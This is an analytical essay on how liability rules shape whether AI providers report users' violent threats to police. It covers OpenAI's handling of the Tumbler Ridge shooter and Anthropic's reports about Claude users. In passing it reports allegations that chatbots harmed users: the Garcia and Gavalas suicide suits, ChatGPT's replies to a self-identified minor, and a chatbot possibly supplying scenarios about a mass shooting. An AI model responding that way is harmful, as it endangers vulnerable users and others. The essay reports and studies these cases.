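# How asymmetric liability shapes whether AI developers act or stay passive on safety

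## Acting, failing to act and the law's incentives

Liability is asymmetric when acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act carry different expected penalties. A doctor who misses a tumour may be sued, but one who orders a needless scan rarely is, so some doctors order more scans than their patients need. Companies that run an AI model or online service and can see what users do on it ("providers" from here on) face the same problem when a user's messages suggest that someone may get hurt. Reporting the user can bring police to the door of a person who was only venting or writing a thriller, while staying silent can leave a real attack unprevented. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, recount that authorities in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported threats she had typed to its model Claude, and that OpenAI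 suspended a user's account without telling the police, and the user later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. How courts and legislatures penalize the two mistakes affects how much evidence a provider will want before it acts, and whether it looks for evidence at all.

OpenAI uses classifiers and other automated tools to scan what users write, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). When these tools flag an account or a conversation, trained staff read it in context, together with the user's behaviour over time, and either dismiss the flag or intervene. The mildest interventions, both listed in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, are warning the user and limiting what the account can do. The company can also end a chat that fixates on violence, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, or ban the user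 and close the user's other accounts. If the messages suggest distress or self-harm, it can alert a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager, or a contact whom an adult user named in advance. The most serious step is a report to the police, which OpenAI reserves for "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It made more than 200 such reports in the third quarter of 2026 but, as Rijo points out, gave no baseline for comparison.

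An omission is a failure to take an available protective step. A provider that bans a user and tells nobody has therefore both intervened and omitted, and a court could look at either the ban or the failure to tell anyone.

### The no-rescue rule

Most lawsuits over a missed threat would include a claim in negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with carelessness. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused the injury by doing so. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the plaintiff's position. Without that duty, the claim fails at the outset, however careless the defendant was.

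Whether a defendant owed a legal duty depends heavily on whether they acted or failed to act. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps into the road. The driver of an oncoming car must take reasonable care to stop, but a bystander who sees the danger has no duty to shout a warning. Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American tort law, people ordinarily owe reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Under section 37, people whose conduct did not create the risk owe no duty of care unless one of a few exceptions applies.

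Under this harsh rule, an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope may legally sit on the dock and watch a stranger drown. The trial judge in *Estate of Cilley v. Lane* (2009), a Maine case about a failure to help an injured trespasser, reasoned that without a special relationship, nobody has a duty to rescue another person, however great the danger or small the effort required.

Plaintiffs most naturally invoke the exception for special relationships. Some of these relationships are with the victim: an innkeeper owes care to guests, and a school to its pupils. Others are with the dangerous person, such as a jailer's with a prisoner or, since the California case *Tarasoff* (1976), a psychotherapist's with a patient who threatens someone. A second exception covers people who created the risk, even innocently. A driver whose car stalls in the road through no fault of their own must still take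 care to protect oncoming traffic. The law also requires anyone who starts a rescue to carry it out with reasonable care. Life of the Law's *Wait, What?* (2013) explains the odd result that a person who helps may be more exposed to a lawsuit than one who walks past. Groninger's *No Duty to Rescue* adds duties that come from statutes. A legislature can, for example, create a duty to report, a legal obligation to tell an authority about specified facts.

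It is not obvious where an AI provider fits in the distinction between acting and failing to act. Plaintiffs have had some early success arguing that the provider created the risk. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, described in Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the negligence claim proceed because the defendants, by releasing the chatbot to the public, had created a foreseeable risk they could control. But the ruling tested only whether the complaint alleged enough, the parties settled in January 2026, and the person who died was the user, not a stranger. In a suit that goes further, the widow of one victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges, among much else, that OpenAI failed to build a product that would alert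 a human when a user was planning imminent harm. OpenAI replies, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

A plaintiff might also argue that a company starts a rescue when it publishes a policy of reviewing threats and calling the police. Abraham and Kendrick give the example of a school that voluntarily supplies crossing guards and one day fails to. But starting a rescue creates a duty only if the failure leaves the victim worse off than if nobody had offered help, or if someone relied on the offer. A stranger attacked by a ChatGPT user would probably struggle to show either.

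The distinction between acting and failing to act was uncertain even before chatbots. Abraham and Kendrick argue that it does not hold up even in the textbook cases, since the driver who hits the pedestrian also failed to brake. The Restatement asks instead whether the defendant's "entire conduct" created the risk, but courts must then decide what counts as creating a risk. American courts long held that a landlord with faulty locks had done nothing to a tenant whom an intruder assaulted. From the 1970s they began to find a duty, and they still disagree on whether it is a special duty to act or the ordinary duty to be careful. The same dispute could arise over chatbot providers, since a company that merely stored a killer's notes looks much like the bystander, while one whose product answered the killer's questions about guns looks more like the driver.

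### Immunity, safe harbor and good faith

A user whom a provider wrongly reported might sue for invasion of privacy, defamation, or breach of the provider's own terms, and some statutes forbid certain disclosures outright. Lawmakers who want more reports can create a permissive exception, which allows an otherwise forbidden disclosure without requiring it. They can also grant immunity, which protects a provider from liability for a given act, or a safe harbor, which is immunity that depends on meeting stated conditions, such as filing the report by a deadline.

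A common condition for protection is good faith, an honest belief that the facts justify the act. A provider that reports a novelist because it sincerely but wrongly believes the novelist is plotting a murder keeps its protection. Laws differ in what basis they require for the belief. Cheon and colleagues note that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, presumes good faith when the belief rests on actual knowledge or on a credible person's account. One of California's rules for psychotherapists requires a serious threat that the patient actually communicated. OpenAI's (2025) policy on government requests for user data allows disclosure without legal process on a "good faith belief" that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and Cheon and colleagues found similar wording at Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A company's own policy cannot confer immunity, but can at most help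 show a court that the company had a standard and followed it.

All of these devices make it cheaper to act. None of them makes it dearer to stay silent.

### A threshold for reporting

A small model shows why that matters. Suppose a provider must either report a user to the police or say nothing. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and S the expected liability for silence if it is. Let D be the expected liability for reporting a user who turns out to be harmless, and c the cost of making a report, mostly staff time. S and D already include the odds that anybody sues and wins. Silence then costs the provider pS on average. A report costs c in every case, plus D in the share of cases, 1 − p, in which the user was harmless. Liability alone favours reporting when

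pS > (1 − p)D + c

and gathering the terms in p gives

p > (D + c) / (S + D).

The right-hand side is the provider's reporting threshold, which is how likely a threat must look before reporting costs less than not reporting. As an illustration, D could be $2,000, which might represent a 1% chance of a $200,000 award, and c could be $500. Nobody has measured the real values.

| Legal position | S | D | Reporting threshold |
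|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, no immunity | $0 | $2,000 | None (the formula gives 125%) |
| Immunity, no duty | $0 | $0 | None (a report costs $500 and saves nothing) |
| Duty, no immunity | $1 million | $2,000 | 0.25%, or 1 user in 400 |
| Duty and immunity | $1 million | $0 | 0.05%, or 1 user in 2,000 |

Without a duty to report, even a provider certain that a user was about to kill someone would save money by keeping quiet. Immunity alone does not change that, because it removes a reason against reporting but supplies none in favour. A duty does supply one, and with $1 million at stake the provider will report users who are almost certainly harmless. Adding immunity to the duty makes reporting cheaper, so the provider will report at a fifth of the probability of harm that it would require under the duty alone.

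Whether 0.25% is too low depends on what the mistakes cost everyone else. Suppose a false report about someone who posed no real danger costs society $20,000 in police time, distress and the occasional wrongful arrest, and a true one averts $2 million of harm. With society's figures instead of the provider's, the same formula gives (20,000 + 500) / (2,000,000 + 20,000), or about 1.0%. A provider that reports at 0.25% is therefore reporting too much, because each report at that margin prevents $5,000 of harm on average and costs a little over $20,000.

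To bring the provider's threshold to 1.0% while D stays at $2,000, lawmakers would have to set S at about $244,000, roughly an eighth of the harm at stake. S can be that low because the provider also bears only a fraction of the cost of a false report. A provider that paid in full for both mistakes would adopt society's threshold on its own, but one that paid the full $2 million for silence and still only $2,000 for a false report would act at 0.12%. Lawmakers could instead leave S at $1 million and raise D to about $9,700, which is the reverse of granting immunity. If S were only $100,000, the threshold would be 2.5%, which is too high, and immunity would lower it to 0.5%, which is too low. Whether immunity helps or hurts in this model therefore depends on S.

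### When nobody knows the penalties

Nobody currently knows S. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI alone was facing more than 50 such suits by September 2026, so a provider could hardly treat S as zero. If a missed threat carries a 2% chance of a $10 million judgment, S is $200,000 and the threshold is 1.2%. If the chance is 10%, S is $1 million, as in the table, and lawyers could defend either estimate.

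In the simple model only the average matters. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that doubt about the legal standard also distorts behaviour directly, because a firm's own conduct shifts its odds of losing in court. In their model x measures how much risk a firm lets through; for a provider, read it as how alarming a conversation can be before staff report it. B(x) is the firm's benefit from that laxity and L(x) the expected cost to others. F(x) is the probability that a court will afterwards set the standard below x and make the firm pay for all of L(x). The firm's expected gain is B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the socially best level, x*, its incentive to become slightly laxer is

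[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

where the primes mark rates of change. The positive term reflects the chance of getting away with it, and it pushes the firm towards too little care. The negative term reflects the fact that each extra bit of caution lowers the probability of paying anything at all, and it pushes towards too much. Which of them wins depends on the numbers. The push towards excess caution is strongest when the total bill is huge and small changes in conduct move the odds a good deal, and a suit over several deaths could well fit that description. If damages cover only the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, the negative term vanishes and firms are simply too lax.

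The usual remedy for patchy enforcement is to divide damages by the probability of punishment, but this sets them too high when the firm has to pay for everything. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that extra uncertainty hurts firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that the worst departures from the standard are the most likely to draw a case. Litigation over missed threats is probably targeted in this way, since the suits follow killings and the chat logs show how plain the warnings were. Uncertainty about D can instead push a provider towards silence, so a provider unsure of both penalties may err either way.

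### Why it can pay not to look

The analysis so far assumes that the provider has read the conversation. Many legal duties begin only with actual knowledge, which means being aware of specific facts, not just being in a position where one should have found them. Such a duty makes reading expensive. If a conversation has a 0.5% chance of being a real threat and S is $1 million, silence would cost the provider $5,000 on average and a report $2,490, so a sensible provider reports and is $2,490 worse off. A provider that never read the conversation owes nothing. Immunity reduces the cost of reading to the $500 cost of the report but doesn't eliminate it.

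Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, warns that an overbroad duty to protect might lead companies to stop monitoring altogether. This duty requires reasonable care to shield a third person from someone's foreseeable violence. Her example of a company with ample warning is *Gavalas v. Google*, which concerns a man who killed himself after long exchanges with the Gemini chatbot. His father alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that nobody restricted it. The complaint could not have cited that number if Google had flagged nothing. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible in American product liability cases to prove what it knew or could foresee.

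There is little direct evidence that AI companies have ignored safety problems to limit their liability. The closest evidence comes from cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that investigators' findings are suppressed so that they can't be used as evidence of negligence.

The law does set a limit. Wilful blindness, as *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) explains it, applies when a firm knows that something is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it; courts then treat the suspicion as if it were knowledge. In the example above, a provider that refuses to look would need to expect about a 50% chance of such a finding before reading became the cheaper course. With immunity for reports, 10% would do, which is an argument for immunity that has nothing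 to do with the reporting threshold. (Both figures leave out the cost of the monitoring itself.)

Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness here, given how much harm has already come to light. That seems right for a company that switches off alerts about dangerous users, but it is less clear for one that never sets them up, because that company suspects no user in particular and knows only that some of its millions of users must be dangerous. A duty that covered what a provider should have found would close this gap, but Lior also warns that too broad a duty could push companies to monitor everyone, with the data eventually going to governments.

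### Motives other than liability

Liability is only part of what motivates a company. OpenAI made more than 200 reports in the third quarter of 2026. It would have made none if its lawyers had believed that S was zero and nothing else counted. They may not believe that S is zero, but conscience and the prospect of headlines about a massacre the company saw coming also count, and both enter the formula exactly where S does. Even with no legal duty, a provider willing to give up about $244,000 of its own money to prevent a $2 million harm would report at 1.0%, the level that is best for society.

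Concern for reputation can also discourage companies from acting. When OpenAI disclosed that it might pass users' conversations to the police, Al-Sibai reported on the news site Futurism that people were "incensed". The anger reflects a harm that the model omits because it falls on users who are never reported. Cheon and colleagues cite research in which fear of coercive intervention led people to hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians. Partly for that reason, they recommend that companies send cases of self-harm to crisis services rather than the police. A user who expects to be reported may stop confiding in the chatbot, leaving both the chatbot and any reviewer unaware that the user needs help.

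## OpenAI, Anthropic and reports to the police

OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge shooter from ChatGPT eight months before the attack and told nobody outside the company. Anthropic has since reported at least three people to the authorities for typing threats to Claude, one of whom says he was joking. No statute or court ruling clearly established what either company had to do, so the cases show how providers behave when they can only guess at the penalties for staying silent and for making a false report.

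### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI stepped up its monitoring after an earlier attack. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring seven bystanders. After the police named him, an OpenAI investigator found that he had used ChatGPT to plan the explosion. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint from *The New York Times*, reports that the company then set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, which alerts staff when a user's conversations become more frightening. Building it suggests that avoiding actual knowledge was not OpenAI's main concern.

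In June 2025 the system flagged a Canadian user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been discussing gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), but the company's leaders applied a "higher threshold" and decided against it. OpenAI says it considered a report but saw no imminent, credible plan to hurt anyone. It banned the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered this only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had named Van Rootselaar as the Tumbler Ridge shooter, according to *OpenAI Bows to Canadian Pressure Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting Failures* (2026).

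On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police with information about her and her use of ChatGPT. By 21 February the company had publicly confirmed the ban and its earlier decision not to report, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

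Banning a possible killer without telling anyone protects the company's product from misuse but does not restrain the user, and it can leave the provider knowing less than before. In this case, the reviewers who had read the first set of conversations never saw the second. The ban has also become evidence against OpenAI. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general when the province sued, argued that the exchanges were so alarming that they set off an internal review. Nobody could have made that argument against a company that had never looked at the conversations.

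### How OpenAI's threshold moved

OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to have trained staff read any conversation in which a user signalled an intent to hurt someone else. If they found an imminent threat, the company might contact the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. OpenAI decided that Van Rootselaar's conversations did not meet that threshold.

Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, followed up on 26 February with a letter, reproduced by the AI Incident Database as *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (2026). OpenAI said it had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user who poses a risk of imminent violence may never mention "the target, means, and timing" to a chatbot. It said that under the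 new criteria it would report the account it had banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026).

OpenAI's published test for notifying the police still sounds strict. In April 2026 the company wrote that it reports an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is close to the standard it had applied the previous June. But reviewers can apparently now infer an imminent risk from a pattern of behaviour, even if the user has not named a school or a date. Nobody outside the company can tell from the wording whether this could lead to many more reports or only a few.

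It is also unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary's letter dates the outside experts' work on them to several months earlier, but the company did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date. The date matters because, before the shooting, OpenAI may already have had a rule that would have led it to report Van Rootselaar but never applied it to her old file. In early March, Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. He later said that OpenAI would do so, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

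No court prompted these changes. O'Leary sent her letter 16 days after the shooting and 11 days before the first lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers may well have raised their estimate of the liability it risked by staying silent, but the company also faced public fury and warnings from Solomon and the premier of British Columbia that they would legislate if voluntary changes fell short. All these pressures arrived in the same fortnight and favored the same changes, so we can't tell how much was due to the fear of being sued.

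### What OpenAI admits and what it denies

OpenAI admits that it flagged the account, considered reporting it to the police and banned the user, but made no report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. In that apology, he acknowledged a mistake but not that the law required OpenAI to act differently.

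The plaintiffs go much further. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. Complaints filed in September also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overrode the investigators. They allege that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. The plaintiffs make the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but do not know it first-hand, and they have not named him as a defendant.

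OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that neither politics nor public relations played a part. That answers the charge about who decided and why, but the statements Bond quotes do not address the claim that investigators recommended a report and somebody above them refused, which The Next Web had also reported in April.

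Which executive made the choice matters little to a negligence claim, because a company is generally liable for its employees' decisions. The motive could affect punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when conduct was especially bad. The investigators' advice matters more. If people whose job is to assess threats wanted to call the police, a jury may doubt that a careful company would have kept quiet. OpenAI could reply that only some of the dozen or so reviewers wanted a report, which suggests the case was close.

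### The lawsuits

The parents of a 12-year-old girl whom Van Rootselaar shot three times were the first to sue OpenAI over the shooting, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia on 9 March. According to The Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026), they claimed that OpenAI had specific knowledge of plans for a mass attack. Seven more suits followed in California in April, including the girl's. The families accused OpenAI and Altman of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting, which means knowingly giving a wrongdoer substantial help. On 2 September, plaintiffs including students, teachers and the principal filed another thirty complaints in the federal court in San Francisco.

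OpenAI responded that month with dozens of motions to dismiss. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company mainly argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there, a court there can more easily compel evidence, and the shooting raises questions about the province's police, schools, mental-health treatment and gun regulation. A judge who accepted this argument would send the plaintiffs elsewhere without deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

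On 21 September, British Columbia announced that it had sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Sharma said the province chose an American court because the United States was where OpenAI decided not to report to the police. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) quotes the province's claim that OpenAI "stayed silent and assumed the risk of anything that transpired as a result". No court had tested that claim or any of the others. The province also complained that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat logs. In October, OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

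OpenAI lost its bid to keep the logs sealed on 3 December. US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that it had given no compelling reason for a blanket seal, and ordered the release of the logs on 8 December with narrow redactions, chiefly for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had relied in part on the Stored Communications Act, the federal law that restricts what communications companies may disclose. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, a user whom a chatbot company reported to the police would have one less ground for suing it, so the company would risk less liability by making a false report.

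Corley decided only what the public may read. Faisal (2026) notes in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that OpenAI's legal responsibility remains undecided and that the plaintiffs planned to file amended complaints on 8 December quoting the conversations at length. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty to report.

The judge hinted at where the cases may be going when she said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems. That makes OpenAI look more like a company that carelessly caused harm than one that failed to prevent it, which is probably the better argument for the plaintiffs. But if OpenAI loses because of what ChatGPT told the shooter, other providers will learn a good deal about their liability for a chatbot's harmful responses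 and not much about their liability for failing to call the police.

Two other cases could fill the gap. The suit over the Florida State University shooting directly raises the question of a duty to warn, because the victims were strangers to OpenAI. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over that attack, and the state sued the company in June 2026 on the separate ground that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe. *Gavalas v. Google* has the clearest evidence of repeated warnings, with 38 alleged flags on one account. But in that case the user himself died, so a ruling on what Google owed him would not settle what a provider owes to people it has never dealt with.

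### Anthropic's calls to the police

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes these details from a police report that *The San Francisco Standard* obtained. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's safeguards had worked "as intended". The man told the newspaper that he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

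Nobody called the police until Tuesday, more than three days after the man sent the messages, which is strange timing for an emergency. He had time to act if he meant what he wrote, and the danger was hardly imminent if Anthropic thought the call could safely wait. Perhaps no human reviewer saw the messages over the weekend, but the company has not explained the delay.

Anthropic also declined to show the police what the man had written, citing internal policy, according to Boguslaw in *The American Prospect*. The officers had to rely on the company's description. Boguslaw reports that the man claimed to have Amodei "in his sights", but according to Common Dreams, Anthropic told the police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The messages may have supported the broader version, but the police could not check without seeing them. A user who is suspected because of a paraphrase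 also has no obvious way to correct it.

In the Florida case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs wrote to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September that she was about to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. About twenty hours later, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the times and wording of both messages. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, human reviewers judged them serious, and the company told law enforcement. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation, according to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

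Deputies arrested the woman at her home without incident. She later said she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff, quoted in *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026). Court records show a charge dated 30 September under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The offence is a second-degree felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. The court scheduled her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. Press reports have not given an outcome.

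The arrest report quotes her messages to the minute, so investigators must have obtained the text, although it is not clear whether Anthropic volunteered it or the police used legal process. A court may have to decide whether messages typed to a chatbot are a threat when a person read them only because software had flagged them. The user faces prison, while Anthropic, as far as anyone has reported, faces no claim and would probably face little liability even if she turned out to be harmless. The earlier illustration put society's cost of a false report at $20,000, which looks low when the result is a felony prosecution.

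In a third case, Anthropic gave the FBI a South Korean user's messages and personal data after he threatened its headquarters. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

Two of the three reports therefore concerned threats against Anthropic itself. Boguslaw reports that the company has begun routinely reporting threats to police departments and tracks the behaviour of "persons of interest" over time. Anthropic needs no special incentive to act on threats against itself. Almost any business would call the police about a man who said he was coming to shoot its staff, and employers generally have to take reasonable care of their employees' safety. The Florida case is the only one of the three in which Anthropic stepped in to protect strangers, as the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have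 done.

That still does not prove that Anthropic reports more readily than OpenAI did in 2025. The woman in Florida named a target, a weapon and a time. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI no longer rules out a report when those details are missing, so her messages might well have passed even the older test. Nobody outside OpenAI could make the comparison properly while the Tumbler Ridge logs remained under seal.

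### What the companies publish

Anthropic's published documents use several different standards, and OpenAI's have changed over time.

| Document | When the company may or will tell the authorities | Commits to reporting? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy in 2025 | An imminent threat to others | No |
| OpenAI's policy since April 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Yes |
| Anthropic's privacy policy, September 2026 | A good-faith belief that disclosure is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property | No |
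| Anthropic's policy on government requests | An emergency that may cause "imminent physical harm or death" | No |
| Anthropic's report on government requests, late 2025 | A "danger of death or serious physical injury" | No |

Anthropic's privacy policy is by far the broadest of these. It could cover a threat to burn down an empty warehouse, which the company's policy on government requests would not, because that policy requires physical danger to a person. The company has not said which standard its reviewers use when they decide to call the police on their own initiative. Users and potential victims can learn from its three documents what the company is free to do, but not what it will do.

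OpenAI has committed itself further, since it now says it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible. The promise is still easy to keep, because OpenAI alone decides whether a risk meets that test. But the next plaintiffs who can show that reviewers read a conversation and did not report it could also use the promise in court, as proof of the standard the company had set for itself.

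AI providers publish counts of their reports to the police even more rarely than they publish their standards for reporting. O'Leary's letter promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", and OpenAI has since disclosed more than 200 reports for the third quarter of 2026. That seems to be the only count of voluntary reports about violence that any AI provider has released. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists zero emergency requests from law enforcement, but it leaves out the reports that Anthropic makes unprompted, according to the Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). A reader could easily take that zero to mean the company had told the police nothing.

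Two hundred reports in a quarter is about one for every four million of the roughly 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week at the start of the year. The figure would be far more useful if OpenAI also published what happened after the reports, because what it has disclosed is consistent with very different outcomes. If each of the 200 users had a 1% chance of being a real attacker, the level at which a report began to be worthwhile for society in the earlier illustration, about two of them would have gone on to attack someone, and the police would have visited 198 people who posed no danger. If the average chance was 20%, the reports would have caught about 40 attackers.

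### Law, reputation and judgement

The law explains OpenAI's silence in June 2025 fairly well. Under the no-rescue rule, the company had no clear duty to protect people in British Columbia from one of its users. It also had reason to think that American privacy law let it disclose a conversation voluntarily only in an emergency. Because silence carried no penalty and reporting carried some risk, the reporting formula gives no level of suspicion at which reporting would have been in the company's interest. This explanation also fits OpenAI's earlier reporting. Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, told the *Times* that the team then reported mainly child-exploitation material, which federal law requires companies to report.

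OpenAI gives a different reason. It told the *Times* that it worried about reports that turn out to be unfounded, because a police interrogation can be so distressing. The woman in Florida may be an example, if her diary was only a diary. The concern is real, and a humane company might have it even if no user could sue. But it is a much weaker reason not to report a user whose case a dozen employees had reviewed and some wanted to report.

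Marple suspects that embarrassment played a part. To report a user, he says, a company has to share evidence of how its own product may be making matters worse, for instance by supplying scenarios to someone who wants to talk about a mass shooting. He did not claim to have seen the Van Rootselaar decision, and he now runs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. But the incentive he describes exists whatever happened in June 2025, and the simple model omits it. Suppose that handing over an unflattering conversation costs a provider $50,000 in bad publicity and legal exposure, whether or not the user is dangerous. A provider that faces $1 million for silence and has no immunity would then report only if the probability that the user is dangerous were at least about 5.2%, up from 0.25% without the embarrassment. The effect is strongest where the chatbot behaved worst, and the police may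 most need to see those conversations.

OpenAI's silence did not keep the conversations private in the litigation before Judge Corley. But most alarming users never attack anyone, so a provider that does not report them will usually face no consequences. If it does report, plaintiffs may use the reported conversation against it. Immunity for good-faith reports would not remove that risk unless it also barred such use, and a legislature would seem to have little reason to go that far.

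The law explains at most part of Anthropic's Florida report. The company reported the woman less than a month after the thirty new suits against OpenAI, and it almost certainly knew about them. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, guesses that it wanted to avoid a case like Tumbler Ridge. That guess could be right even if liability played no part in the decision, because such a case would also have brought terrible publicity. Or the reviewers may simply have read that a woman with a new gun was about to shoot people at a sheriff's office and thought that the sheriff should be warned. Yahoo's chief information security officer, Sean Zadig, described his own company's obligation to act on such messages as "maybe not a legal one, but an ethical one".

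Marple and Zadig disagree about whether it should become a legal one. Marple thinks the police are better placed than company employees to judge which threats are credible, and he wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports as banks do. Zadig objects that compelling companies to do this might make them agents of the government, so that their searches of users' messages would violate the American constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. He would rather leave the judgement to the company, whose investigators can look at a user's location, earlier posts and apparent means of carrying out a threat. But as the San Francisco case shows, if the company makes the judgement and then withholds the messages, the police can't assess its conclusion.

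### Whether a report would have changed anything

British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". But a call might not have been enough. Mother Jones (2026) reports that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar before the attack, and this knowledge had not been enough to prevent it.

It is unclear whether a report to the police would have changed the outcome. Officers who already had concerns about a young person might have taken alarming chat logs far more seriously than officers who had never heard of her, and they would have had eight months to look into her access to guns. But talk about gun violence may not have been grounds for an arrest, and a visit in the summer of 2025 might have changed nothing by the following February. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that police can do little with reports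 that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". If, as OpenAI says, the conversations revealed no imminent plan, they would have given police little basis for urgent action.

OpenAI has an interest in this uncertainty. In arguing over where the trial should be held, it told the court that the shooting implicates the province's police, mental-health services and gun regulation. At trial, it could use the same list to argue that others might have stopped the attack. Plaintiffs in a negligence case ordinarily have to prove that proper care by the defendant would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A court could therefore find that OpenAI had a duty and carelessly breached it, but still rule for the company because it doubted that the RCMP would have prevented the attack if OpenAI had called.

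That rule fits badly with the decision a provider faces. Suppose a report in June 2025 had a 30% chance of preventing the shooting. It would have saved 2.4 of the eight lives on average, which is surely enough to justify a telephone call, but OpenAI would owe nothing for staying silent because 30% is less than half. At 60%, the company would owe damages for all eight deaths, although a call would have saved 4.8 lives on average. Liability for silence thus depends heavily on how a court thinks the local police would have responded, and a reviewer in San Francisco reading an alarming conversation from a small town in another country has almost no way of predicting that.

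## The emergency exception in US communications privacy law

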